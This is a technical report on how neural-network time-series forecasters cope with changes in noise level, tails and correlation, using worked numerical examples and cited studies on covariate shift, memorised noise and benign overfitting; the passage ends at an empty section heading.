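# Robustness of neural networks to non-stationary noise in time series

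## Signal, noise and the ways noise can change

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as hourly electricity demand, the daily return of a share index or a temperature reading every second. Neural networks that forecast such series learn from past data that mixes a repeatable pattern with random variation. A network is robust to non-stationary noise if it stays accurate when the random variation changes in size or structure but the underlying pattern stays the same. Without this robustness, forecasts get worse when a plant replaces a sensor with a cheaper one or a market goes from a calm quarter to a turbulent one.

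Statisticians, signal engineers and machine-learning researchers have each worked on parts of this problem, but they use the words "stationary", "drift" and "noise" in different senses. Defining these terms and illustrating them with a small numerical example clears up much of the confusion.

### Forecasters, direction classifiers and the three periods

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write a forecaster as a function from the past L values of a series, the look-back window, to the next H values, the horizon. The training set consists of windows cut from historical series, each paired with the values that followed it, its target. With L = 4 and H = 1, the series 14, 8, 12, 6, 12, 8 yields two pairs: the window (14, 8, 12, 6) with target 12, and the window (8, 12, 6, 12) with target 8. Training adjusts the network's weights to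 bring its outputs close to the targets, usually in mean squared error. Real windows are longer. Berthelier and colleagues used look-backs of 168 and 504 steps on electricity, solar and traffic data, with horizons from 24 to 504 steps.

A direction classifier takes the same kind of window and outputs only whether the series will rise or fall. Fang and Lin (2020), in *Prior knowledge distillation based on financial time series*, used the past 50 minutes of returns on two Chinese share indices to predict the direction over the next 1 to 12 minutes. Direction classifiers are usually scored by hit rate, the share of up or down moves they predict correctly. Guessing scores about 50% when rises and falls are equally common, and in finance the improvement over guessing can be very small. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) lists overall accuracies between about 47% and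 53% for three families of time-series foundation model, MOMENT, Lag-Llama and TiRex. These models are forecasters pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training.

Developers divide the history into three consecutive periods. They use the training period to set the weights, the validation period to make choices such as the network's size and when to stop training, and the test period, which comes last, to calculate the reported score. A random shuffle would put some future values in the training set and inflate the score. Fang and Lin used 3000 samples for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. They repeated the whole procedure ten times on data from 2016 to 2019 because one stretch of market history may not resemble the next. Repetition was also needed because, with 300 test samples, chance alone moves a hit rate near 50% by about three percentage points.

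A network overfits when it fits accidental features of the training data, which makes its error higher on new data than on the training data. Deep networks tend to fit predictable samples first and noisy ones later, as *Amortized Predictability-aware Training Framework for Time Series Forecasting and Classification* (2026) notes, so it matters when training stops. In *Generalisation in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (2019), a network with 15 inputs was trained on about 13 months of daily American market data and tested on the following six months, and it overfitted when training ran longer. However, the noise may also change at the boundary between the training and test periods, so a gap between training and test error does not by itself prove overfitting.

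### The series as signal plus noise

Write each observed value as

y(t) = s(t) + n(t).

The signal s(t) is the part of the series that past values help to predict and that keeps the same form over time. The noise n(t) is the remainder, on which the predictor should not rely. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, a survey by Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), repeats an older, related decomposition of a series into trend, seasonal component and residual. The residual is close to the noise but can differ from it, since it may still contain a lasting pattern that the trend and seasonal component both miss.

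Some noise is partly predictable. If errors come in runs, the last error helps to forecast the next one while the runs last. Such a component still counts as noise if its pattern does not persist from one period to another.

Here is a series to carry through the rest. The signal alternates 13, 7, 13, 7 and so on, three above and three below an average of 10. The noise is +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1. The sum is

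14, 8, 12, 6, 12, 8, 14, 6.

In the series above, the signal has variance 9 and the noise has variance 1. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal variance divided by the noise variance, which is 9 here. Engineers often state it in decibels, as 10 times its base-10 logarithm, so this series has an SNR of about 9.5 dB. Noise with a tenth of the signal's variance gives 10 dB, equal variances give 0 dB, and noise with ten times the signal's variance gives −10 dB. In real data, nobody observes s(t) separately, so every SNR is an estimate that depends on some model of the signal.

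Noise also sets a limit on accuracy. Suppose that the target is y = f(x) + ε, where x is the window, f the best possible rule and ε a random error with mean zero and variance σ². For a network f̂ fitted to a random training sample, the expected squared error at x is

[f(x) − E f̂(x)]² + Var f̂(x) + σ².

The first term is the squared bias, the error that would remain with unlimited training data because the network cannot represent f. The variance term measures how much the fitted rule would differ from one training sample to another. The last term is irreducible noise. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) states that the usual use of this formula assumes f and the distribution of ε both stay the same from training to deployment. Research on non-stationary noise studies what happens when the distribution of ε changes.

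A parallel result holds for probabilistic forecasts. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) splits expected log loss into the conditional entropy of the future value, given the available information, and the distance between the model's distribution and the true one. A larger model can reduce only that distance, because the entropy falls only if the forecaster gets better information, such as readings from a second sensor.

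A forecaster's error can therefore rise without any fault in the model. A forecaster with the alternation 13, 7 built in exactly has a mean squared error of 1 on the series above. If the noise variance rises to 9, its error also rises to 9, and retraining cannot reduce it. In a simulation in *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025), an optimal linear forecaster predicted a Gaussian process with additive noise at several SNRs. As the noise fell, its error approached a lower bound computed from the data, but it stayed above that bound at every SNR. The gap was widest where the noise was strongest, so noise both raises the minimum achievable error and makes it harder to reach.

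### Regimes and the kinds of change

A series is strongly stationary if shifting any set of times by the same amount leaves the joint distribution of its values at those times unchanged. Liu and Lehrmann (2022), in *DynaConF*, write this as p(y(t₁), …, y(tₖ)) = p(y(t₁+τ), …, y(tₖ+τ)) for every τ. Noise is stationary if n(t) meets this condition, whether or not the full series does, so neither the distribution of the noise nor its dependence over time changes. A noise regime is a period in which the noise keeps the same statistical properties, and a regime shift is a change from one noise regime to another.

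Shifts differ in pace. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurrent change, and the size of the noise can change in any of these ways. It may jump from 1 to 3 overnight (abrupt), switch back and forth for a while before settling at 3 (gradual), rise slowly through 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 (incremental), or return to 3 every winter (recurrent). The pace determines how much data from the new regime a developer has when the errors begin to grow. Shifts also differ in what changes, and there are six cases to distinguish.

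**Level.** Adding 20 to every value changes the series to 34, 28, 32, 26, 32, 28, 34, 26. The average rises by 20, but the variances of the signal and the noise stay the same. Electricity consumption and road traffic often drift upwards in this way over the years.

**Scale of signal and noise together.** Doubling every value gives 28, 16, 24, 12, 24, 16, 28, 12. The signal variance is now 36 and the noise variance 4, so the SNR is still 9. A change of units or a recalibrated instrument can have this effect. Instance normalisation corrects for changes of level and of common scale. It subtracts each window's mean and divides by the window's standard deviation, then reverses both steps on the forecast.

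**Noise variance alone.** If the noise triples and the signal stays the same, the series becomes 16, 10, 10, 4, 10, 10, 16, 4, and the SNR falls from 9.5 dB to 0 dB. The signal still alternates regularly, but the pattern is now hard to see. A direction classifier also loses accuracy. In the original series, all seven moves match the signal's direction, but with the larger noise two of them disappear because 10 follows 10.

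The tails or correlation of noise can change while its variance stays constant. If the noise becomes 0, 0, 0, +2, 0, 0, 0, −2, its variance is still 1, and the series becomes 13, 7, 13, 9, 13, 7, 13, 5. Most readings are now exact and a few are far off, which statisticians call heavier tails. One extreme reading is not yet a regime shift, and *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) distinguishes single unpredictable time steps, which can occur in a stable series, from shifts that affect a whole segment.

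Correlation over time is harder to spot. If the noise is +1 four times and then −1 four times, the series is 14, 8, 14, 8, 12, 6, 12, 6. These are the original series' eight values in a different order, so the histogram is the same. But the first four average 11 and the last four average 9, which looks like a drop in level. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, make the general point that high serial correlation leaves little effective information for telling real drift from noise.

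Correlation in the noise also affects how hard forecasting is. *Matching of signal, noise and hardware timescales for filtering and forecasting* (2026) tests a physical reservoir computer, a device whose fixed internal dynamics perform most of the computation a neural network would otherwise do. Forecast error rose with the noise level, but at a given level it also had a local peak at one correlation time. When the task was to predict the noise itself, errors were lowest at the longest correlation time, and the device did better when the forecast horizon was shorter than the noise's correlation time. Reporting only the SNR therefore leaves out correlation, which can matter a good deal.

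Noise can affect a model's inputs or its targets. Suppose a cheap sensor supplies the input window and a calibrated meter supplies the value to predict. If the sensor deteriorates, the window (13, 7, 13, 7) may arrive as (16, 10, 10, 4) while the target is still exactly 13. If the meter deteriorates, the window is exact but the target may read 16 or 10 instead of 13. In ordinary regression, the error term absorbs noise in the targets. Noise in the inputs does more harm because it weakens the estimated relation between input and outcome. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) discusses this effect, called attenuation.

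For prediction, though, weakened coefficients are not necessarily wrong. A network trained on noisy windows has about the right weights for equally noisy inputs. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats clean training inputs and noisy deployment inputs as the main case of interest for prediction. In most forecasting, inputs and targets are also less distinct than in the example of the two instruments, because each new reading is first a target and then part of the next input windows. More noise in the series therefore adds noise to both inputs and targets.

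**The relation between past and future.** In the last case, the signal changes to a repeating pattern of 13, 13, 7, 7, while the noise stays the same size. One such series is 14, 12, 6, 8, 12, 14, 8, 6. The histogram is again identical, but the old rule, which forecasts a low value after every high one, is now wrong half the time. Allowing for noise will not fix these errors because they come from the change in the signal.

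### Covariate shift and concept drift

Machine-learning researchers sort such changes by two distributions: P(X), which describes the inputs, and P(Y | X), which describes the outcome for a given input. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed, and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). *Drift Happens* (2026) uses these definitions and adds label shift, a change in the distribution of the outcome alone. Huang and colleagues instead write "concept shift", and *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) notes that an influential earlier survey by Gama and co-authors uses "concept drift" for changes in either distribution. This report uses the term only for changes in P(Y | X).

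The change of rhythm is a clear case of concept drift, because the same window now has a different continuation. Changes of level and of common scale are covariate shift only if we assume that a single rule, such as "reflect the last value about the window's average", is right at every level. Windows around 30 never occurred in training, so we cannot tell from the training data alone what should follow them. The network may not have learned the rule, in which case it fails on the new windows even though P(Y | X) has not changed.

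A change in noise variance looks at first like another covariate shift. The inputs have become more spread out and the signal obeys the same law. That reading is mistaken, and the mistake has consequences for the choice of remedy. The law connects the future to the true signal, whereas the network receives the signal with noise on top. With s for the unseen signal values in the window, and with noise that is independent from one moment to the next,

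p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | s) p(s | x) ds.

More noise in the window doesn't change how the future signal depends on s, but it does change p(s | x), the distribution of the signal given the readings, and therefore the best forecast for a given window. In the running example, the best linear forecast from the latest reading alone is 10 minus 0.9 times that reading's deviation from 10 when the noise variance is 1. When the variance is 9, the multiplier falls to 0.5. A reading of 14 should therefore lead to a forecast of 6.4 at the lower noise level and 8 at the higher one.

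In the first chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Storkey warned that a change in a hidden variable can alter P(y | x) even where a model of P(y | x) had worked well before. He classed changes in measurement separately, as domain shift. Zuo and Wang (2026) give an example in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*. Their outcome is the sum of two causes and a random error. The forecaster observes one cause directly and the other only through a noisy stand-in. All the random terms have variance 1, and the best weight on the stand-in is 1/2. If further noise of variance 16 is added to the stand-in, its best weight falls, by the same algebra, to 1/18, even though the mechanism that produces the outcome has not changed.

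Huang and colleagues list sensor replacement as a cause of covariate shift. This is right if the new sensor only changes the magnitude of the readings, but if it is also noisier, P(Y | X) changes as well.

Noise in the targets alone is milder. It widens P(Y | X) without moving its centre, so the best forecast of the value stays the same and only the stated uncertainty needs correction, which models of changing variance can provide. Noise with heavier tails but the same variance and correlation is an intermediate case. The best linear rule does not change, but a better non-linear rule would now discount extreme readings.

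One can often tell from the inputs which change has occurred, but not from a single statistic. The variance of the running series rises from 10 to 18 whether the noise variance or the signal variance increases by 8, but the best multiplier is −0.5 in the first case and about −0.94 in the second. The correlation between neighbouring values distinguishes these two cases. Zuo and Wang found that simple summaries such as variances and correlations also distinguish the shifts in many of their cases, but they prove that some shifts have identical effects on the inputs and still favour different predictors. Telling those shifts apart requires outcomes from the new regime.

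### A non-stationary series can have stationary noise

In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a fresh random step. With a starting value of 10 and the running example's noise as the steps, the walk goes 11, 12, 11, 10, 9, 10, 11, 10. Its variance grows in proportion to time, so after 100 independent steps of variance 1, the standard deviation around the starting point is 10. The series is therefore non-stationary, even though its steps are stationary noise. The best one-step forecast is still always the last value, and its error always has variance 1. RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, classes random walks as cases in which the joint distribution changes but the conditional distribution does not.

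In the running example, the expected value is 13 at odd times and 7 at even times, so the series is non-stationary even though its noise is stationary. A series can also keep a constant average for years while its noise goes through several regimes. Saying that a series is non-stationary is therefore different from saying that its noise is, and a test for one is not evidence for the other.

Liu and Lehrmann argue that forecasting depends more on the conditional distribution than on the joint or marginal one, because using a network with fixed weights and a fixed window assumes that the conditional distribution never changes. The random walk only partly supports this. Its conditional distribution stays the same, but a network trained while the walk was near 10 may still forecast badly when it reaches 30 if it learned typical values instead of the rule "repeat the last value".

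"Non-stationary noise" has a special sense in Fang and Lin's work. In one simulation, they add a multiple of the difference between two past prices to the quantity that determines the label, then reverse the sign of this term in the test period. Within the training period, the term can be predicted perfectly from the window. It is noise by the definition above because its form changes. But the reversal is also concept drift and a much harsher test than a rise in variance, so results from one kind of test do not carry over to the other.

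| Change | The series 14, 8, 12, 6, 12, 8, 14, 6 becomes | Question that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 34, 28, 32, 26, 32, 28, 34, 26 | Do the old and new periods match once each has its own mean subtracted? |
| Common scale | 28, 16, 24, 12, 24, 16, 28, 12 | Do they match after division by a single constant? |
| Noise variance | 16, 10, 10, 4, 10, 10, 16, 4 | Is the scatter around the pattern larger while the pattern is the same size? |
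| Tails | 13, 7, 13, 9, 13, 7, 13, 5 | At equal noise variance, are extreme errors more common? |
| Correlation | 14, 8, 14, 8, 12, 6, 12, 6 | Does one error help to predict the next more, or less, than before? |
| Input or target noise | Depends on which instrument changed | Did the readings in the window get noisier, or the values that score the forecast? |
| Relation of past to future | 14, 12, 6, 8, 12, 14, 8, 6 | With the noise averaged out, does the same past lead to a different future? |

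## Why a rule fitted at one noise level fails at another

When the noise variance in the running example rises from 1 to 9, the best multiplier on the latest deviation shrinks from −0.9 to −0.5, but a trained network keeps the old multiplier. This mismatch would reduce its accuracy even if it had learned exactly the right rule for its training period from unlimited data. Real networks learn from limited data, so their weights also fit some of the random noise in the training set, and more variable inputs magnify the resulting forecast errors. The two problems need different remedies, because more data from the same noise regime reduces the fitting of random noise but doesn't correct the outdated multiplier.

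### The right weight for the wrong noise

The smallest possible predictor has one input and one weight. Let the signal value s have mean zero and variance 1, and let the reading be x = s + n, where the noise n is independent of s and has mean zero and variance v. The predictor estimates s as wx. Its error is (1 − w)s − wn, and because signal and noise are independent, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + w²v.

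The first term is the error from shrinking the signal, and the second is the error from the remaining noise. Their sum is smallest at w = 1/(1 + v), where it equals v/(1 + v).

At the training noise variance of v = 0.25, an SNR of about 6 dB, the best weight is 0.8 and the error is 0.20. If the variance rises to 4, an SNR of about −6 dB, the error with the old weight is 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.60. This is much worse than the error of 1.00 from ignoring the reading and always predicting the mean. Refitting the weight to 0.2 would reduce the error to 0.80.

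| Predictor | Error at noise variance 0.25 | Error at noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.8, fitted at 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| Weight 0.2, fitted at 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Always the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the target is a later noisy reading instead of the signal itself, fresh noise adds v to every entry in a column, so the differences within the column stay the same.

The error rises from 0.20 to 2.60, but only 0.60 of that rise is unavoidable, and the other 1.80 comes from the outdated weight. A weight w adds (1 + v)(w − w*)² to the error of the best weight w*, where 1 + v is the variance of the reading. A weight that is off by 0.6 therefore adds 1.80 in the noisy regime but only 0.45 in the quiet one, so trusting the readings too much increases the error more than trusting them too little. A weight does worse than predicting the mean when it is more than twice the current best weight.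 The weight of 0.8 passes that point when v exceeds 1.5, six times its training value.

The failure is easy to miss when the noise falls instead of rising. If a developer fits the weight at v = 4 and v then falls to 0.25, the error drops from 0.80 to 0.65. A chart of recent errors would show an improvement, although refitting the weight would cut the error to 0.20.

Longer windows reduce the excess error caused by the mismatch if they contain repeated evidence about the same signal. Suppose that sixteen readings share one signal value and have independent noise. Their average has noise variance v/16, so the best weight on the average is about 0.985 at v = 0.25 and 0.8 at v = 4. Keeping the weight of 0.985 at v = 4 gives an error of 0.243, which is 21% above the best possible error of 0.200. With a single reading, the error was 225% above the best possible. The benefit depends on the noise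 being independent, because averaging does not reduce an error that all sixteen readings share.

Rubinstein (2023), in *It's a super deal*, tested this on recurrent networks, which read a series one value at a time and carry an internal state forward. Each network had 20 neurons and was trained on sine waves, triangle waves or parabolas at a single noise amplitude of 0, 0.15, 0.4 or 0.75. Networks trained without noise continued clean curves well but predicted poorly when the noise was about as large as the curve's range. On the parabolas, a network trained at amplitude 0.15 coped with inputs at 0.15 and 0.4, but at 0.75 it failed on the two narrower curves. Training at 0.4 helped slightly. The paper plots trajectories but gives no error values, so it confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

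The same work shows why noise persists inside such a network. To a first approximation, the internal state equals its noise-free value plus the amplitude of the input noise multiplied by a factor that depends on the trained weights. Rubinstein also cites an earlier test on the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic benchmark. Networks trained at higher noise levels relied more on their own internal dynamics and less on the input, while a network trained on clean data reacted strongly to tiny disturbances. The one-weight predictor also relies less on its input when w falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

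A network could in principle estimate the noise level from the window and adjust its weights accordingly. Training on a single noise regime does little to encourage this, so adding noise to the training inputs (noise injection) can help.

### How memorised noise grows

Linear regression by least squares allows an exact calculation of the memorised part. The training set has n independent samples with p Gaussian inputs each. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². If X is the table of training inputs and ε the column of training noise, the fitted weights differ from the true ones by

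(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

This is the memorised noise. It is a fixed mixture of the particular errors in the training targets, and each new input multiplies it. Averaging its squared effect over training samples and new inputs gives

excess error = σ² × trace(Σ_test Σ_train⁻¹) / (n − p − 1),

where the two Σ are the covariance matrices of the inputs in the test and training periods, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For uncorrelated inputs, the trace is just the sum over inputs of test variance divided by training variance. The formula holds for n greater than p + 1. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, cite an earlier result with the same trace divided by n, which is nearly the same thing when samples far outnumber inputs.

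With n = 200 training examples and noise variance σ² = 1, a regression on 10 inputs has an excess error of 10/189, or 0.05. With 100 inputs the excess error is 100/99, or 1.01, so memorised noise roughly doubles the total error even before any shift. If the variance of every input then quadruples, so do the excess errors, to 0.21 and 4.04. The small model's total error rises from 1.05 to 1.21, while the large model's rises from 2.01 to 5.04.

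Least squares with p inputs fits a share p/n of the target noise, so the expected training error is 0.95 for the small model and 0.50 for the large one. A wide gap between training and validation error within the old noise regime is a sign of memorised noise, but a mismatched weight gives no such sign until the noise changes.

Time-series windows are especially prone to this failure because neighbouring readings are similar. If two adjacent readings each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98, their sum, scaled by 1/√2, has variance 1.98, and their difference, on the same scale, has variance 0.02. The training data therefore contain almost no information about how the target depends on the difference, so its fitted weight is mostly due to chance. Adding independent noise of variance 0.25 to each reading raises the variance of the sum by 13% but multiplies the variance of the difference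 by 13.5. The trace rises from 2 to 14.6 and the excess error grows more than sevenfold, although the variance of each reading rises by only 25%.

The formula assumes that the old weights are still correct for the new inputs, as they would be if real swings in the input had grown and the target had followed. When the additional variance is noise, both causes of error contribute. Input noise of variance τ² adds τ² times the sum of the squared true weights, plus τ²σ² × trace(Σ_train⁻¹)/(n − p − 1) through the memorised part. A refitted rule could avoid some of the first term. Overlapping windows are also not independent samples, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect on a real forecaster.

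### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network can have far more weights than training samples without its error becoming very large, so substituting the number of weights for p would be meaningless. The local slope does carry over to deep networks. A small disturbance to the inputs changes the output by roughly the disturbance times the network's slope at that point, so independent input noise of variance τ² adds about τ² times the sum of the squared slopes to the output's variance. Networks that fit noise tend to have steep slopes, because they must give different outputs for nearly identical windows whose targets differ by chance.

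Borovykh, Oosterlee and Bohté (2019), in *Generalization in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting*, express this through curvature. They add independent noise of standard deviation α to each input and expand the loss as a Taylor series. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise does, which leaves

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ α² trace(H).

The input Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs, so its trace measures total curvature. To keep the rise in loss below a tolerance δ, the trace must stay below 2δ/α², where α is the noise amplitude. Doubling α therefore cuts the permitted curvature to a quarter.

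In the one-weight example, the approximation is exact. The loss (s − wx)² has second derivative 2w², which is 1.28 at w = 0.8. Raising the noise variance by 3.75 therefore adds ½ × 3.75 × 1.28 = 2.40, which is the full increase from 0.20 to 2.60. The curvature is a property of the loss, so even a straight-line forecasting function has a curved squared loss, and a steeper line gives greater curvature.

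A network needs more than low curvature to forecast well. A network that always outputs the same number has an input Hessian of zero and is unaffected by input noise, but its forecasts are useless. Borovykh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and in their experiments they look for the point where a network is smooth enough to resist noise but still follows the signal.

In the simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden nodes learned to reproduce 100 values of pure noise almost perfectly, and its curvature rose sharply as its training error fell. Next, networks of one and ten layers were trained to predict a noisy sine wave from its last five values. Across 20 trained networks, the gap between training and test error grew roughly linearly with curvature, and longer training increased both. In one comparison, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 (variance 0.09), a smooth network had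 a test error of 0.14 and a curvature trace of 0.004, while an overtrained one had a test error of 0.43 and a trace of 29.1.

The pattern also appeared in daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne from 1988 to 1990. With 10,000 training steps, the test error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on batch size. Halving the number of steps reduced the error to about 0.36 and cut the trace by a factor of three to four. The market data are less convincing. With a batch size of 100, the shorter run had the lower error, 2.65 against 2.80, but the trace was 0.73 in both runs. The hit rates were between 49% and 51.3%, and chance alone moves a hit rate by about four percentage points over a test period of about 130 trading days.

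None of these experiments changed the noise between training and testing. When Borovykh and colleagues increased the noise in the sine wave, they trained new networks on the noisier series. Their results therefore link smoothness to accuracy only when the noise stays the same. The argument that smoothness also makes networks robust to a change in noise depends on the Taylor expansion, which is reliable only for small disturbances. Borovykh and colleagues describe changing noise distributions as an open problem.

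The input Hessian is a safer basis for such a measure than the weight Hessian. In a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. This rescaling changes the curvature with respect to the weights but not the inputs.

In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) trained three-layer ReLU networks on synthetic data until the training error almost vanished, then changed the variance of the test inputs in ways that linear theory classes as helpful or harmful. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were training samples, the networks behaved as the theory predicts. When they had fewer, both kinds of shift increased the error, though the harmful kind increased it more. The width of the hidden layers did not affect either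 result. A forecaster with a look-back of 168 or 504 steps and thousands of training windows has fewer input dimensions than samples, so linear theory can rank the shifts it will meet but is not a reliable guide to how much they will change its error.

### Series with almost nothing to learn

In financial series, the signal may be so weak that nearly everything a flexible model picks up is noise. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (Andreoletti, 2026) makes the standard assumption that prices are a martingale, meaning that the expected future price, given all present information, is today's price. The best forecast under squared error is therefore a flat line at the last price, as with the random walk, and a larger model has no further structure to learn.

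Andreoletti then compares two ways of learning from n past windows, with a horizon of H steps and noise of variance σ² per step. The first is a linear rule that multiplies the last price by a single fitted coefficient. Its expected squared error is the unavoidable minimum, Hσ², plus a term proportional to 1/n. The second is a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the most similar window in the training data and copies what followed it. This rule reproduces the training data perfectly, but its error on a new window contains both the new noise and the copied noise, which are independent and contribute Hσ² each. Its expected squared error is therefore at least 2Hσ², however much training data there is.

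The proof applies when the noise variance is the same in both periods. If it differs, the same algebra gives a minimum error of H(σ²_test + σ²_train), because the memorised noise keeps the variance it had in training. A rule that memorises a period with variance 4 and runs in one with variance 1 therefore has at least five times the unavoidable error. If the two variances are swapped, its error is at least 25% above the unavoidable level.

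Andreoletti's empirical test used the euro–dollar exchange rate at 30-second intervals from the end of 2020 to July 2025. Each trading day supplied one window of 451 past values and 30 future ones, which gave 811 windows for training and about 233 for testing. The flexible model was PatchTST, a Transformer that cuts the input window into short patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others. Its average squared error was 1.71 times that of the one-coefficient rule, and it did worse on 92% of the test windows. The paper's text also gives the error as nearly three times larger and the share as 94%, which does not match its own calculations. The gap was wider in preliminary runs with larger models.

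This is good evidence that capacity can hurt when there is no signal, but the theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests. Unlike a network trained with early stopping or a penalty on large weights, a nearest-neighbour rule never averages over similar windows. The paper also claims that expressive networks approach the flat forecast as data accumulate, but this requires training error and true error to converge for every rule the network can represent. Copying the nearest neighbour violates that requirement, since its training error is zero and its true error stays at double the minimum. The factor of two therefore applies to a model that memorises completely, not to large models in general. The test covers only one currency pair, with fewer than a thousand training windows, and its linear benchmark has the correct form of the answer built in.

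### When overfitting is harmless, and whether that survives a shift

Memorising noise does not always harm prediction. Very large models sometimes fit their training data perfectly, noise included, and still predict new data almost as well as possible, which is called benign overfitting. The theory is clearest for linear regression with more inputs than samples, where infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero weights converges to the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm interpolator.

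*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) summarises when this interpolator is harmless: a fairly small group of input directions must contain most of the target, and the remaining directions must be numerous and similar in variance. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), which set out the original theory, adds that the variances must have a small sum compared with the number of samples. To state this more exactly, let k be the number of strong directions and let λ stand for the variance of each weak one. The effective number of weak directions is

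R = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²),

which equals their plain count when all the variances are the same. Overfitting is benign when k is far below n, R is far above n and the weak directions together have little variance relative to n times that of the strongest direction. The excess error from memorised noise is then, up to a constant factor, σ²(k/n + n/R).

The weak directions absorb the noise. The interpolator has to fit every training error, but it can spread the adjustment over thousands of directions, and a new input barely overlaps with the training inputs in any of them. Suppose n = 200 and σ² = 1, with 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 20,000 weak ones of variance 0.001. The excess error is about 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, only slightly more than if the regression had used the 10 strong directions alone.

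Dependence between samples does not destroy the effect. *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Models with Over-Parameterization* (2022) derives error bounds for dependent data, and these reduce to the earlier ones, up to constants, when the dependence disappears. A change in the inputs is a greater threat. Mallinar and colleagues show that if the variance in the strong directions grows by a factor a and in the weak directions by a factor b, the excess error becomes roughly

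σ²(a × k/n + b × n/R).

Noise that affects all inputs independently adds the same variance to every direction. In the example, noise of variance 0.25 raises the variance in the strong directions from 1 to 1.25, so a is 1.25, and in the weak directions from 0.001 to 0.251, so b is 251. The interpolator had put the memorised noise in the weak directions, where it was harmless only because new inputs had almost no variance there. With the added variance, the excess error rises from 0.06 to about 2.6.

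A larger model is not necessarily more robust. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that more over-parameterisation improves robustness, which follows from the formula if b stays fixed while R grows. But when independent noise of variance τ² enters every direction, the formula's additional term is σ²τ²n divided by the total variance of the weak directions. Splitting the same total among twice as many directions leaves that term unchanged. Benign overfitting also requires the total to be small relative to n, so the condition that makes the interpolator harmless under stable noise also makes it fragile to new input noise.

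Tang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They prove that benign overfitting persists after a shift if the overall variance in the weak directions stays similar or falls, however it is distributed among them. They also construct a case in which the test inputs have variance 1 in every direction. In that case, the error of ridge regression, which penalises large weights, shrinks no faster than 1/√n for any strength of penalty. Principal component regression, which discards the weak directions and regresses on the strong ones, achieves the faster rate of 1/n if the signal lies entirely in the strong directions. Both analyses assume that the weights relating the target to the inputs stay the same. With additional input noise, this assumption holds in weak directions that contain no signal, but in the strong directions the mismatch in weights adds further error.

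Mallinar and colleagues checked the pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with linear models that fitted the training labels exactly. Adding random noise to the test images increased the variance in the weak directions and reduced accuracy. Blurring the test images lowered that variance and, surprisingly, made accuracy higher than on the original images.

Most forecasters that read raw windows cannot meet the conditions for benign overfitting. R cannot exceed the number of input directions, so a window of 168 readings cannot supply an R far above several thousand training samples. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye, 2026) gets around this limit by generating many new features from each window. The method passes the last few readings through thousands of cosines with random frequencies, like a two-layer network whose first layer is never trained.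 It then fits a minimum-norm linear rule to the most recent observations and updates the rule at every step, using a numerically stable matrix factorisation to keep rounding errors from building up.

On a synthetic non-linear series with a fitting window of 20 observations, the average test error was 1.00 with 2 features and 3.17 with 16. It rose to 820 at 20 features, where the model can only just fit every point, then fell to 0.78 with 64 features and 0.54 with 16,384. Researchers call this fall after the peak double descent. A model with slightly too much capacity can therefore predict far worse than a much larger one.

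The method also has a forgetting factor, which gives older observations less weight so that the model can follow a changing series. Above 20 features, Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye obtained the same test errors to four decimal places with and without forgetting, because a rule that passes exactly through all 20 points does so whatever their weights. Any adaptation has to come from the short window, which drops each observation after 20 steps.

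On real one-minute euro–dollar data, the method's error was 1.359, practically equal to an established kernel method's 1.356 and well below a linear filter's 2.329. On Portuguese electricity demand, which has strong daily and weekly patterns and less noise, the linear filter had the lower error, 0.952 against the method's 1.010. The currency result is compatible with Andreoletti's because the benchmarks differed. The linear filter used 20 past values and continually re-estimated their coefficients, whereas Andreoletti's benchmark had a single coefficient on the last price. Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye did not report how a last-price forecast would have done. They suggest that the additional features help the model react to regime shifts, but the noise in their synthetic series kept the same distribution throughout, and they did not vary the noise level in the real series.

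## How a network can learn noise as if it were signal

A network can learn noise without memorising anything, because some noise follows a pattern that predicts the target well throughout the training period and then changes. A network that has memorised random errors will do poorly on fresh data from the same period, but one that has learned a temporary pattern will do well, so neither more of that data nor a smaller network will fix the problem. If the pattern later reverses, the network can do worse than guessing.

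Fang and Lin simulated a network learning noise as if it were signal in 2020, to explain why neural networks disappoint on financial data. They also proposed a remedy that builds traders' rules of thumb into the network. The simulation is still a clear demonstration of the problem, but it is weaker evidence for the remedy than it first appears.

### A pattern that reverses

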